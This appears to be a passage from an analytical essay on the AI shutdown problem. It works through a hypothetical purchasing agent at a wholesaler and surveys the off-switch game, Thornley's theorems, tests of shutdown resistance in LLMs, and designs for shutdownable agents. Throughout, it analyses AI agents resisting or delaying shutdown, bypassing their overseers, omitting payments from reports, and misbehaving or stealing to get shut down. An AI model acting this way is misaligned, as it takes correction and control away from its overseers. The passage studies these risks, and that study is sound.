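The argument does not assume that the agent fears death, which is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". Filing a tax return helps people avoid trouble whatever their goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file one.

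The argument also gives an agent more reason to protect its goal than to keep any particular program running. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an agent may have no reason to preserve one running instance. If the board replaced the agent with a newer model that had the same notes and instructions, the old agent would have little reason to object. It would have more reason to object to being replaced by human buyers if it expected them to pay higher prices.

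The first premise is uncertain for current systems. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, grants that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising anything. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, replies to this kind of worry that an agent need only act as though it had a goal. He also gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example where the fourth premise fails, because it presumably doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so. An agent that reads the firm's email and controls some of its servers might be able to learn of a planned shutdown and prevent it.

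Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usual argument doesn't address the fifth premise in enough detail. An agent may have several goals, and an action that serves one may damage another. Suppose the purchasing agent expects to save the wholesaler €180,000 by staying on, but also gives weight to the board's wishes. It accepts shutdown if it counts defying the board as equivalent to losing €300,000, but not if it counts defiance as equivalent to losing only €100,000. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know its goals and their weights, and we can't infer either from instrumental convergence alone.

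Thorstad also objects to a later step. Writers on AI risk use the argument to answer people who say that we could simply switch off a dangerous system. To do so, it must show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with one of those goals often wouldn't further it by causing a catastrophe to avoid shutdown. This seems right, but revoking an ordinary deployment doesn't involve such stakes. The wholesaler would have a problem if the agent delayed its own shutdown by three months at a cost of €60,000, and Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.

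### The value of the time left

How much an agent has to gain by avoiding shutdown depends on how much of its task remains. Suppose it earns a reward $r$ in every period in which it runs and nothing once it has stopped. Let $g$, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a reward loses in value with each period of delay. With $n$ periods left, the value at stake is

$$V = r + rg + rg^2 + \dots + rg^{n-1} = \frac{r(1-g^n)}{1-g}$$

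For $r=1$ and $g=0.99$, this is about 4.9 with five periods left and 99.3 with 500 left.

Interfering with shutdown usually involves some loss for the agent too, such as time it could have spent on its task. If interfering loses the agent $c$ and lowers the probability of shutdown by $d$, it is worthwhile when $dV > c$. With $c = 10$ and $d = 0.5$, an agent with five periods left would gain only about 2.5, which is less than $c$, so it does better not to interfere. With 500 periods left, it would gain almost 50. Interfering becomes worthwhile once the agent has 23 periods left or more.

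The discount factor matters as much as the number of periods. At $g=0.5$, $V$ can never exceed 2, even for an endless task, so this agent would never give up 10 to avoid shutdown. But it would also be a bad purchasing agent, because it would refuse to pay slightly more this month for a contract that saves money all year.

The relevant $n$ is the number of periods the agent's goal covers, which can be much smaller than the number in the deployment. If the wholesaler's agent treats each of its 20,000 orders as a separate task, it has very little to lose from being stopped at any moment, even though the deployment lasts two years. If it is told to minimise costs over the whole mandate, then for the same work its goal covers far more periods.

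If the mandate has a fixed end date, the agent's stake in continuing falls as that date approaches. With monthly periods and the same discount factor, the stake is about 19.0 in month 3 and 8.6 in month 15. The agent therefore has most to lose from shutdown early on, when the wholesaler can still leave easily. If the agent expects the mandate to renew automatically, and it does, the stake may never fall.

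The formula also assumes that nothing of value happens after shutdown. If the agent's goal is cheap purchasing, whoever does it, then a replacement that earns $s$ per period reduces the stake to

$$\frac{(r-s)(1-g^n)}{1-g}$$

If the replacement is 95% as good, an agent with 500 periods left has only about 5 at stake, about as much as an agent with five periods left and no replacement. A good replacement may therefore weaken the agent's reason to resist as well as lower the principal's exit cost. It wouldn't weaken that reason if the agent's goal were to make the savings itself.

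### The off-switch game

The agent discussed so far knows exactly what it should achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that tries to do what a human values but is uncertain what that is. This agent learns something about its own goal when the human decides to switch it off.

In the game, a robot considers an action that has value $U$ to a human. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer. If it defers, it proposes the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

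Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a new vendor. It thinks the switch is worth +10 to the wholesaler with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a human who never makes mistakes, good proposals go ahead and bad ones don't, so the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

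The agent therefore does best to leave the off switch working.

In general, if the human never makes mistakes, deferring yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 otherwise, or $\max(U,0)$. This is never less than the $U$ from acting or the 0 from switching off, so deferring is at least as good on average as either. If the agent thinks $U$ could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better on average than both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

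The result requires the human's choice to depend on $U$. The agent would learn nothing about $U$ from a random shutdown, so it would never gain by leaving itself open to one.

The result also changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, rejecting a good proposal or approving a bad one. Deferring then yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

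which is worse than acting once $e$ exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, deferring is better only while

$$e < 1-p$$

If the possible gains and losses are equal, the agent should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

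They also analysed a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how steeply the human's probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The agent gains more from deferring when it is unsure and when the human's approval closely follows the action's real value. It gains less when it is confident in a guess that the human may overrule. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that five statistics determine the agent's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that,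 when the human has limited rationality, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a single decision and left repeated ones to later work. Over a long deployment, the condition for deferring, $e < 1-p$, could easily become harder to meet, because $p$ rises as the agent learns what the wholesaler likes and $e$ rises as the board loses touch with the market. In the first month, with $p$ at 0.6 and $e$ at 0.05, deferring is worth 5.5 and acting 2. By month 15, $p$ may be 0.9 and $e$ 0.15. Acting is then worth 8 and deferring 7.5, so the same reasoning that made the agent defer now leads it to bypass the board. This would be entrenchment through the agent's own incentives, though none of these studies has tested it on a real deployment.

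A real agent also has sources of information besides the board. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes such sources, and that an agent with access to them might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether the action is worthwhile. For example, the purchasing agent could wait for next quarter's prices.

### When deferring stops paying

Neth's objections concern how little it takes to break the result. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable, so Rob gains only 0.5 by deferring. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, asking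 is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Rob therefore does better not to ask if $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%. Such errors could come from a noisy line, or from people who lie, deceive themselves or answer strategically. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

Neth argues that Rob can value Alice's answer as information without having reason to defer to her, because deferring means doing what she chooses. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, Rob could listen to Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said, for an expected value of 40, while obeying her would be worth slightly less. A board therefore can't assume that an agent willing to listen will also obey.

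Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. The theorem that agents should value it assumes that they maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating also takes so much computation that real systems can only approximate it, and an agent that expects to make mistakes in updating can have reason to refuse even free information.

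Neth accepts that it can be rational for an agent to overrule a person who is probably wrong, provided that the agent's initial beliefs are sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because the agent would defer and learn, so designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal in advance. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

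When an AI agent and the human it assists have different information, the agent may have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that avoiding shutdown is sometimes optimal play in such cases. More communication between the two never lowers their expected payoff, but it does not always make the agent defer to the human. The wholesaler in month 15 is in a similar position, because its agent has notes on 31 vendors that no one on the board has read.

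### Thornley's theorem

The off-switch game describes one kind of agent, which tries to satisfy human preferences, and Thornley wanted a result that covers many more kinds. He defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

His first theorem concerns an agent that can influence the button. Suppose there is a 50% chance of shutdown if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent shutdown, and 90% if it tries to cause it. The theorem applies to agents that satisfy six conditions:

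1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose.
2. The agent looks at least one step ahead, predicts what it would do next in each case, and judges its present options accordingly.
3. The agent does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button. Two histories that differ only in this respect are equally good to it.
4. If two outcomes are equally good to the agent, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
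5. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a smaller one.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and to cause shutdown if it prefers to shut down.

The proof treats the three actions as gambles. The agent looks ahead and sees that it would have a 90% chance of continuing to run if it tried to prevent shutdown, 50% if it did nothing, and 10% if it tried to cause shutdown. Under conditions 3 and 4, the attempt itself makes no outcome better or worse, so the gambles differ only in their probabilities. Condition 6 then requires an agent that prefers to keep running to choose the 90% gamble, and one that prefers shutdown to choose the 10% gamble. Conditions 1 and 5 ensure that these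 comparisons are consistent.

An agent that causes its own shutdown may sound harmless, but it too takes the decision away from the principal. Suppose the purchasing agent counts its total savings to date and expects rising steel prices to eat into them for the rest of the mandate. Shutdown in October would protect its total, while leaving the wholesaler without a buyer before Christmas. (Thorstad leaves this half out of his own definition of the problem, because people might want an agent to encourage its shutdown if running on would lead to catastrophe.)

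An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one would leave the shutdown button alone. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be so neutral. He imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. It prefers four facts in a short run to three, so it must also prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. The agent can therefore be neutral between each long run and at most one short run, which makes at most six neutral pairs. In the other 30, it prefers one of the two runs. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it regards any two prospects as equally good unless it prefers one of them. Thornley hopes to avoid the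 problem by training agents with incomplete preferences.

The first theorem assumes that attempts to influence the button use no resources. In practice they take time and computing power, but Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent may still be willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as any reasonably patient researcher would, and places no value on running for an extra day without discovering anything. It then prefers zero facts today and 101 tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by shutdown. So it would give up all 50 of today's facts if that prevented tomorrow's shutdown. More patient agents would give up more. A higher $g$ in the horizon formula has the same effect, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to discount at a constant rate.

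### How agents respond to a request to stop

Thornley's first theorem links an agent's preference to its behaviour, but doesn't establish whether the agent will prefer to keep running. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that trained agents probably would in some unfamiliar situations. Their argument, as Thorstad presents it, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to means that a sufficiently patient agent will no longer choose shutdown. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

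Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if its training never included one, because it has learned something general about theft. It could similarly learn something general about shutdown requests. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore seems to give little evidence about current language models, which do apply much of what they learn to new situations. Training may still include too few shutdown requests for a model to learn the right lesson, which Thorstad accepts as a reasonable concern.

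Thorstad's main objection to Thornley is that a preference can depend on a request. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop.

A request could change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it could give the agent evidence that continuing would do harm, so that the agent expects a better outcome from shutdown. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold in that case, but they lead the agent to accept or even seek shutdown. This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness. An agent that thinks the board is usually wrong about ovens will learn little from the board's request.

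The agent could also care about respecting the request itself. It would then rank a history in which it defied a request below one in which it complied, even if everything else were the same. Such an agent violates condition 3, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley had considered agents with an aversion to manipulating the button, and argued that nobody can yet verify that training has made such an aversion general and strong enough. An agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers thought of. Thorstad replies that training could be quite imperfect without producing an agent so indifferent to people that it would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

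Thorstad is right that the theorems need further premises about what agents value before they support a conclusion about existential risk. The theorems are more worrying for an ordinary revocation, because an agent could care a good deal about people's wishes and still resist a little when it thinks the board is making a mistake. His point about requests also applies only after someone has made one. The purchasing agent has 15 months to influence whether the board asks it to stop. For example, leaving a doubtful payment out of its monthly report would not defy any request, but it may keep the board from making one.

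### Tests on current models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown during an unfinished task. How often they did so varied greatly with the model and the instructions.

Unclear instructions may explain much of this resistance. Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that it disappeared in three leading models when the instructions spelled out how to comply with the shutdown. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model may keep working without any aim of preserving itself if nobody has clearly told it that the order to stop takes priority over the order to finish.

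An agent that cares only about the result should welcome a better successor, so the second finding need not count against the instrumental argument, even though permanent replacement is about as final as a shutdown can be. In the formula with a replacement, $s$ is then larger than $r$, and the value of staying on is negative. The finding fits both an agent that confuses its instructions and one that pursues its goal very consistently. A test with a worse replacement would distinguish the two more clearly.

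Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about Schlatter and colleagues' results. The study used only one kind of task, a list of maths problems, in which nothing the models did could cause serious harm. Most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models, xAI's Grok 4. He suggests that one could read the results for the other 12 as evidence against widespread resistance.

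The tests are also weak evidence about long deployments, because a model halfway through some maths problems has almost nothing at stake. But if unclear instructions are the main reason models avoid being stopped, a long mandate creates many opportunities for them. The wholesaler's agent has a standing instruction to keep the shelves full for 24 months, and an order in month 15 to stop contradicts it. The agent may also have notes from month 4, when a fraudster sent it a message about suspending purchases and the operator told it to ignore unusual messages of that kind.

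## Designing agents that accept being stopped

Clearer instructions might be enough to make today's models stop on request. A designer who doesn't want to rely on how instructions are worded can try to change the agent's aims so that it gains nothing by avoiding shutdown.

### Four requirements

Nate Soares and colleagues described what people should be able to expect of such an agent in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad lists their requirements. The agent should:

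1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

To tolerate a shutdown, an agent only has to do nothing at the right moment. Staying correctable for 24 months is harder. In that time the wholesaler's agent may run on several successive models, write thousands of notes and start many sub-agents, and any of these could bring in a reason to resist. For example, a sub-agent whose only goal is to clear its queue of invoices might put off a shutdown until the queue is empty. If one such change a month had a 1% chance of ending the system's willingness to stop, and the chances were independent, the probability of losing it at some point would be

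$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\%$$

A test in the first month couldn't detect this. Heartbeats would still cut off a sub-agent's access regardless of its aims, but they can't make it report a half-finished payment.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. As Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe it, the designer adds a correction to the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. The correction changes with circumstances, so that the agent always expects the same value from shutdown as from continuing. In a simple version, the agent receives on shutdown an extra

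$$C = \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue}] - \mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{shutdown}]$$

Suppose the purchasing agent expects to save €180,000 if it continues and nothing if the board stops it. $C$ is then €180,000. If the probability of shutdown is $p$, the agent expects

$$p\,(0+180{,}000)+(1-p)\,180{,}000 = 180{,}000$$

whatever $p$ is. It would lose by spending even €100 on preventing shutdown, or on causing it.

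The same sum shows why the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. A broken switch changes only $p$, and the agent gains nothing from a change in $p$. If a software update disables the stop program, the agent won't spend any time repairing it. If the stop program slows down ordering, the agent even has a reason to remove it. So the agent fails Soares and colleagues' requirement about repairs, and it also has no reason to make its sub-agents stoppable.

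The correction also removes the agent's reason to prepare a handover. If good notes would make shutdown €20,000 less costly for the wholesaler, $C$ falls by €20,000 and the agent's total stays the same. The agent plans as though shutdown could never happen. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, observes that it would make long-term investments even when people will almost certainly stop it before those investments pay off. Suppose the board announces that it will stop the agent in a month, ten months before the mandate ends. A vendor offers a discount of €4,000 a month, only on automated orders, for €20,000 in advance. The agent accepts because it plans for eleven months of discounts, but the wholesaler gets only one and loses €16,000. An agent like this could buy well and look after its systems for two years, but the wholesaler would have to make contract limits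 and handover notes part of the agent's ordinary work and give them a value that doesn't depend on shutdown.

It is also unclear how to give a language model such a correction. Thornley points out that Armstrong, and later Koen Holtman, specified a utility function but no way to train an agent to have it. The training method can strongly affect whether an agent accepts being stopped. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms in a small grid environment where the agent could be interrupted. An agent trained with Rainbow, which learns the values of actions, allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, which adjusts behaviour directly, learned to resist it.

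### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to prefer some runs to others of the same length, but to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The length of a run is the time until someone shuts the agent down. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A, and has no preference if it would choose at random.

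Under this proposal, the wholesaler's agent would prefer a 12-month run that saved €300,000 to one that saved €200,000. But it would have no preference between either of these and a 24-month run, even one that saved €5 million. People's preferences can have a similar structure, though it sounds incoherent. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Such preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's theorem that useful agents are rarely neutral doesn't apply to agents that have them.

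Another option is to train the agent not to resist shutdown. Thornley considers that worth trying, but what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. He expects a rule about trajectory lengths to be easier to train because it is simpler.

Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between long and short runs without choosing at random whether to resist shutdown. An agent in the real world never chooses between runs of known length, he says, because both lengths remain possible whether or not it resists. Accepting a shutdown may mean a 99% chance of stopping this month and a 1% chance of stopping next month, while resisting reverses those odds. He then assumes that a competent agent is neutral, meaning that it won't give anything up to shift probability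 between run lengths it has no preference between. Similarly, if you like every flavour at an ice cream shop equally and a wheel decides which one you get, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

Suppose the purchasing agent can accept a planned shutdown or spend this month obstructing it. If it accepts, it saves €10,000 this month and has a 10% chance of a second month, in which it would save another €20,000. If it obstructs, it saves nothing this month but has a 90% chance of the second. The expected savings are €12,000 for accepting and €18,000 for obstructing, so an agent that maximises expected savings will obstruct. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length:

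| | Accept | Obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Savings if it stops after one month | €10,000 | €0 |
| Savings if it stops after two months | €30,000 | €20,000 |

Accepting is better in both rows, so the neutral agent accepts. Thornley argues that this will nearly always be the case, because resistance nearly always uses up time or computing power.

If one option is better for a short run and the other for a long one, the agent needs a further rule. Thornley derives one from some additional conditions. Let $X_l$ be the prospect that option $X$ offers if the run has length $l$, and $u_l$ the agent's utility for runs of that length. The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

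$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which its own actions can change. The neutral agent leaves this probability out, so it acts as though it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Designers can still give some lengths more weight by changing the scale of $u_l$. The agent can also make investments. It would give up €10,000 this month for €30,000 next month, since the sum over the two lengths is €30,000 for investing and €20,000 for taking the money now.

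### The training reward

To produce such preferences, Thornley and colleagues let an agent go through the same small task several times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same run length. In the tasks, the agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. On attempt $i$, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

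$\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $N$ is the number of earlier attempts on which the agent chose the current length, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, keeps the agent from getting more reward for a long run simply because it offers more coins.

Suppose an agent can choose a long or a short run, $\lambda=0.5$, and it always collects everything it can. Its reward on the first attempt is 1 whichever length it chooses. If it chooses the long run first and repeats it on the second attempt, the exponent is $1-\tfrac12$ and the second reward is about 0.71. If it switches to the short run, the exponent is $-\tfrac12$ and the second reward is about 1.41. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't deliberately alternate. Always choosing the long run gives a total reward of 1.71 over two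 attempts, while tossing a coin each time gives 2.06 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that, over any series of more than one attempt, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

### Experiments so far

Thornley and colleagues first trained very simple agents on nine grids. In one, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the delay button. The ideal agent presses it half the time and collects the best coin within reach whether or not it pressed the button. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and vary their run lengths, and training took little longer than with an ordinary reward.

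Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their online account of the paper reports that neural-network agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen run lengths on grids they had not seen before. The PPO agents collected 11% more than agents trained with an ordinary reward, and the A2C agents collected 18% more. On a measure of how randomly agents chose between lengths, where 1 is as random as a fair coin toss, the PPO and A2C agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, about the same as an agent that picked one of two lengths 79% of the time.

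Cullen and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by current standards, on 2,048 written questions. Each question offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run was 99.5%. After training, it was 49% on 500 questions about new kinds of task, and both models almost never chose the bad options.

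A further 500 questions tested whether the models had also become neutral, which they had not been trained to be. In each question, a model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely, and doing so always raised its expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
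| Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The difference between the rows matters for a long deployment. After training, a model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never have interfered. But systems often draw answers at random according to their probabilities. If each opportunity carried an independent 30% chance of interference, the chance of at least one attempt in ten opportunities would be 97%.

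Control questions suggest that Qwen learned roughly the intended rule, since it still favoured a later shutdown when this also improved its score within each length. Llama became reluctant to choose a later shutdown even then, so it may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". Both models answered multiple-choice questions about scores, and neither had a long task of its own or a real shutdown to avoid. The results show that the training can carry over to a new kind of question, but not that it would last through two years of purchasing.

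### A neutral agent at the wholesaler

A neutral agent could do most of what the 24-month mandate requires. If two runs both end in month 15, training can make the agent prefer the one with better notes. It could learn to avoid risky contracts in the same way. This is an advantage over utility indifference, where the correction cancels the value of a good handover.

Thornley also explains why a neutral agent would look after equipment. Designers can define shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that damage doesn't count as shutdown. A neutral rubbish-collecting robot would still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. At the wholesaler, the agent would back up its notes and make sure that someone pays the server bill. But under this definition, if the board revokes the agent by cancelling its bank mandate or letting the server contract lapse without sending the signal,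 this also counts as damage, and the agent may have reason to prevent it. The operator should therefore send the signal first.

The agent might also block a shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, an agent builds a factory on top of its own off button because that is the most convenient site. The purchasing agent could move its work to a cheaper server that the stop command doesn't reach. Thornley recommends several independent ways of stopping the agent, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

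Another gap arises when the agent can make arrangements before it learns some news. Suppose it will save €10,000 in each of two months, after which steel prices are equally likely to rise or fall. If they rise, it runs for a third month and saves nothing more. If they fall, there is an 80% chance that the board stops it after the second month, but a third month would save €30,000. Its three-month runs save €25,000 on average. If it sets up a program beforehand that resists shutdown only when prices fall, cutting the chance of being stopped from 80% to 20%, that average rises to about €33,000, while two-month runs still save €20,000. A neutral agent would therefore set up the program if it were free. If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, a cost above about €4,200 would deter it. Thornley expects such arrangements to be expensive, and usually visible too, because a neutral agent won't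 pay to hide them from people who might shut it down.

Sub-agents are a more serious problem. Thornley argues that an agent can easily make exact copies of itself, which would also be neutral, but would need a whole training process to make capable sub-agents that aren't neutral. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a commenter defending the design accepts that it guarantees nothing about sub-agents, because a neutral agent would start them whenever that looked useful enough for every run length. The argument about copies also seems weak for the wholesaler. Its agent can rent another company's model to chase late deliveries instead of training one, and that company may never have trained its model to be neutral. Meeting the requirement that the system stay correctable as it grows therefore still depends on somebody checking each new part.

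### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed giving an agent the goal of being shut down. People would make shutdown depend on the agent doing useful work, and they would have to keep the switch out of its reach. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, in which such an agent would shut itself down immediately if it could.

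Thornley and colleagues object that the agent might behave badly on purpose to get itself shut down. A long mandate makes this worse. Suppose the wholesaler promises to shut the agent down after 24 months of good purchasing, and each month of delay reduces the value of shutdown to the agent by 1%. If misbehaviour leads to shutdown after one month with probability $q$, and otherwise the agent is never shut down, misbehaving is better for the agent when

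$$0.99\,q > 0.99^{24}$$

or when $q$ exceeds about 79%. A board that found 10,000 unwanted ovens on order would surely be likelier than that to stop the agent. With a one-month task, $q$ would have to exceed 100%, so misbehaviour would never pay. The agent would look after equipment and contracts only as the price of its eventual shutdown. If the board stopped it early out of suspicion, it would have what it wanted and no reason to help with the handover.

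If a temporary shutdown is enough to satisfy the agent, the wholesaler could shut it down every month and restart it the next day. If only a permanent shutdown would satisfy it, the agent might try to ensure that no one could ever turn it back on, and Thornley and colleagues warn that this could do serious harm.

### Short horizons

An agent that cares only about the current month has little to gain from avoiding shutdown next month. In 2022, David Dalrymple suggested giving agents a shutdown timer. The agent's utility function would cover a limited period, after which the agent would prefer to shut down. Thornley and colleagues think such a timer would help, but doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

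A month is long enough for the purchasing agent's 20,000 separate orders, but contracts and equipment are harder. Suppose a contract saves €5,000 this month but costs €3,000 in each of the next 12. A one-month agent would sign it, and the wholesaler would lose €31,000. The agent would also skip maintenance on a cold store that will fail in spring, and leave no notes for the next month's agent.

The operator could correct this by including what the agent leaves behind in its monthly score. It would deduct €36,000 when the agent signs the contract and add credit for good notes and well-kept machines. The agent could then have an incentive to plan ahead without having one to stay on. But someone has to estimate these amounts, and the agent may gain from misleading that person even if it gains nothing from later months. By month 15, the wholesaler may have nobody left who can judge whether a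 contract is good.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that same-length preferences reduce performance too much. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins on a grid, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad compares the reasoning to that of a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he'll be richer without paying, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

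The number of coins lost in this example has no upper limit, but with two possible run lengths, an agent that collects everything within reach still gets at least half of what the best run offers. Thornley and colleagues chose not to score agents on total coins because that would reward the preference for longer runs that they want to avoid. They also point out that a real-world agent wouldn't choose run lengths at random, because it chooses between uncertain prospects.

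That reply removes the coin tosses, but a neutral agent can still give up expected money. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. Either way, it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance of that is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals, so the expected totals are about $100 and $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it $1 more than honest work whether it is shut down early or late. It gives up 97% of the expected money, far more than in Thorstad's coin example.

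Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike theft and try again. He presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case people fail to make agents that do what people want or that reliably avoid resisting shutdown. But retraining only works for faults that somebody notices, and a theft from a vendor could go unnoticed for months. Thorstad thinks we should establish how likely and how harmful shutdown resistance is before accepting such drawbacks.

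A neutral agent may be only moderately less useful to the wholesaler. The board decides how long the mandate lasts, and most good purchasing pays off within that time, so the agent rarely needs to extend its own run to be useful. But a neutral agent also won't use resources to prevent an unauthorised shutdown, such as a fraudster trying to send the stop signal just before Christmas, so the wholesaler has to protect the signal.

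## The economics of irrevocable plans

An agent that accepts being stopped leaves the board free to decide when to stop it. Economists disagree about how much of that freedom is worth keeping. A board that can withdraw later can act on what it learns in the meantime. But vendors may not invest in a plan that the board can cancel at any time, so a board sometimes gains by promising not to cancel.

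### What the option to withdraw is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how much wild land to develop when nobody can undo the development and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the wilderness. They argued that if more information is on the way, preserving the land has an extra value, because the owner can still develop it later. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that this extra value, known as quasi-option value, depends on the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

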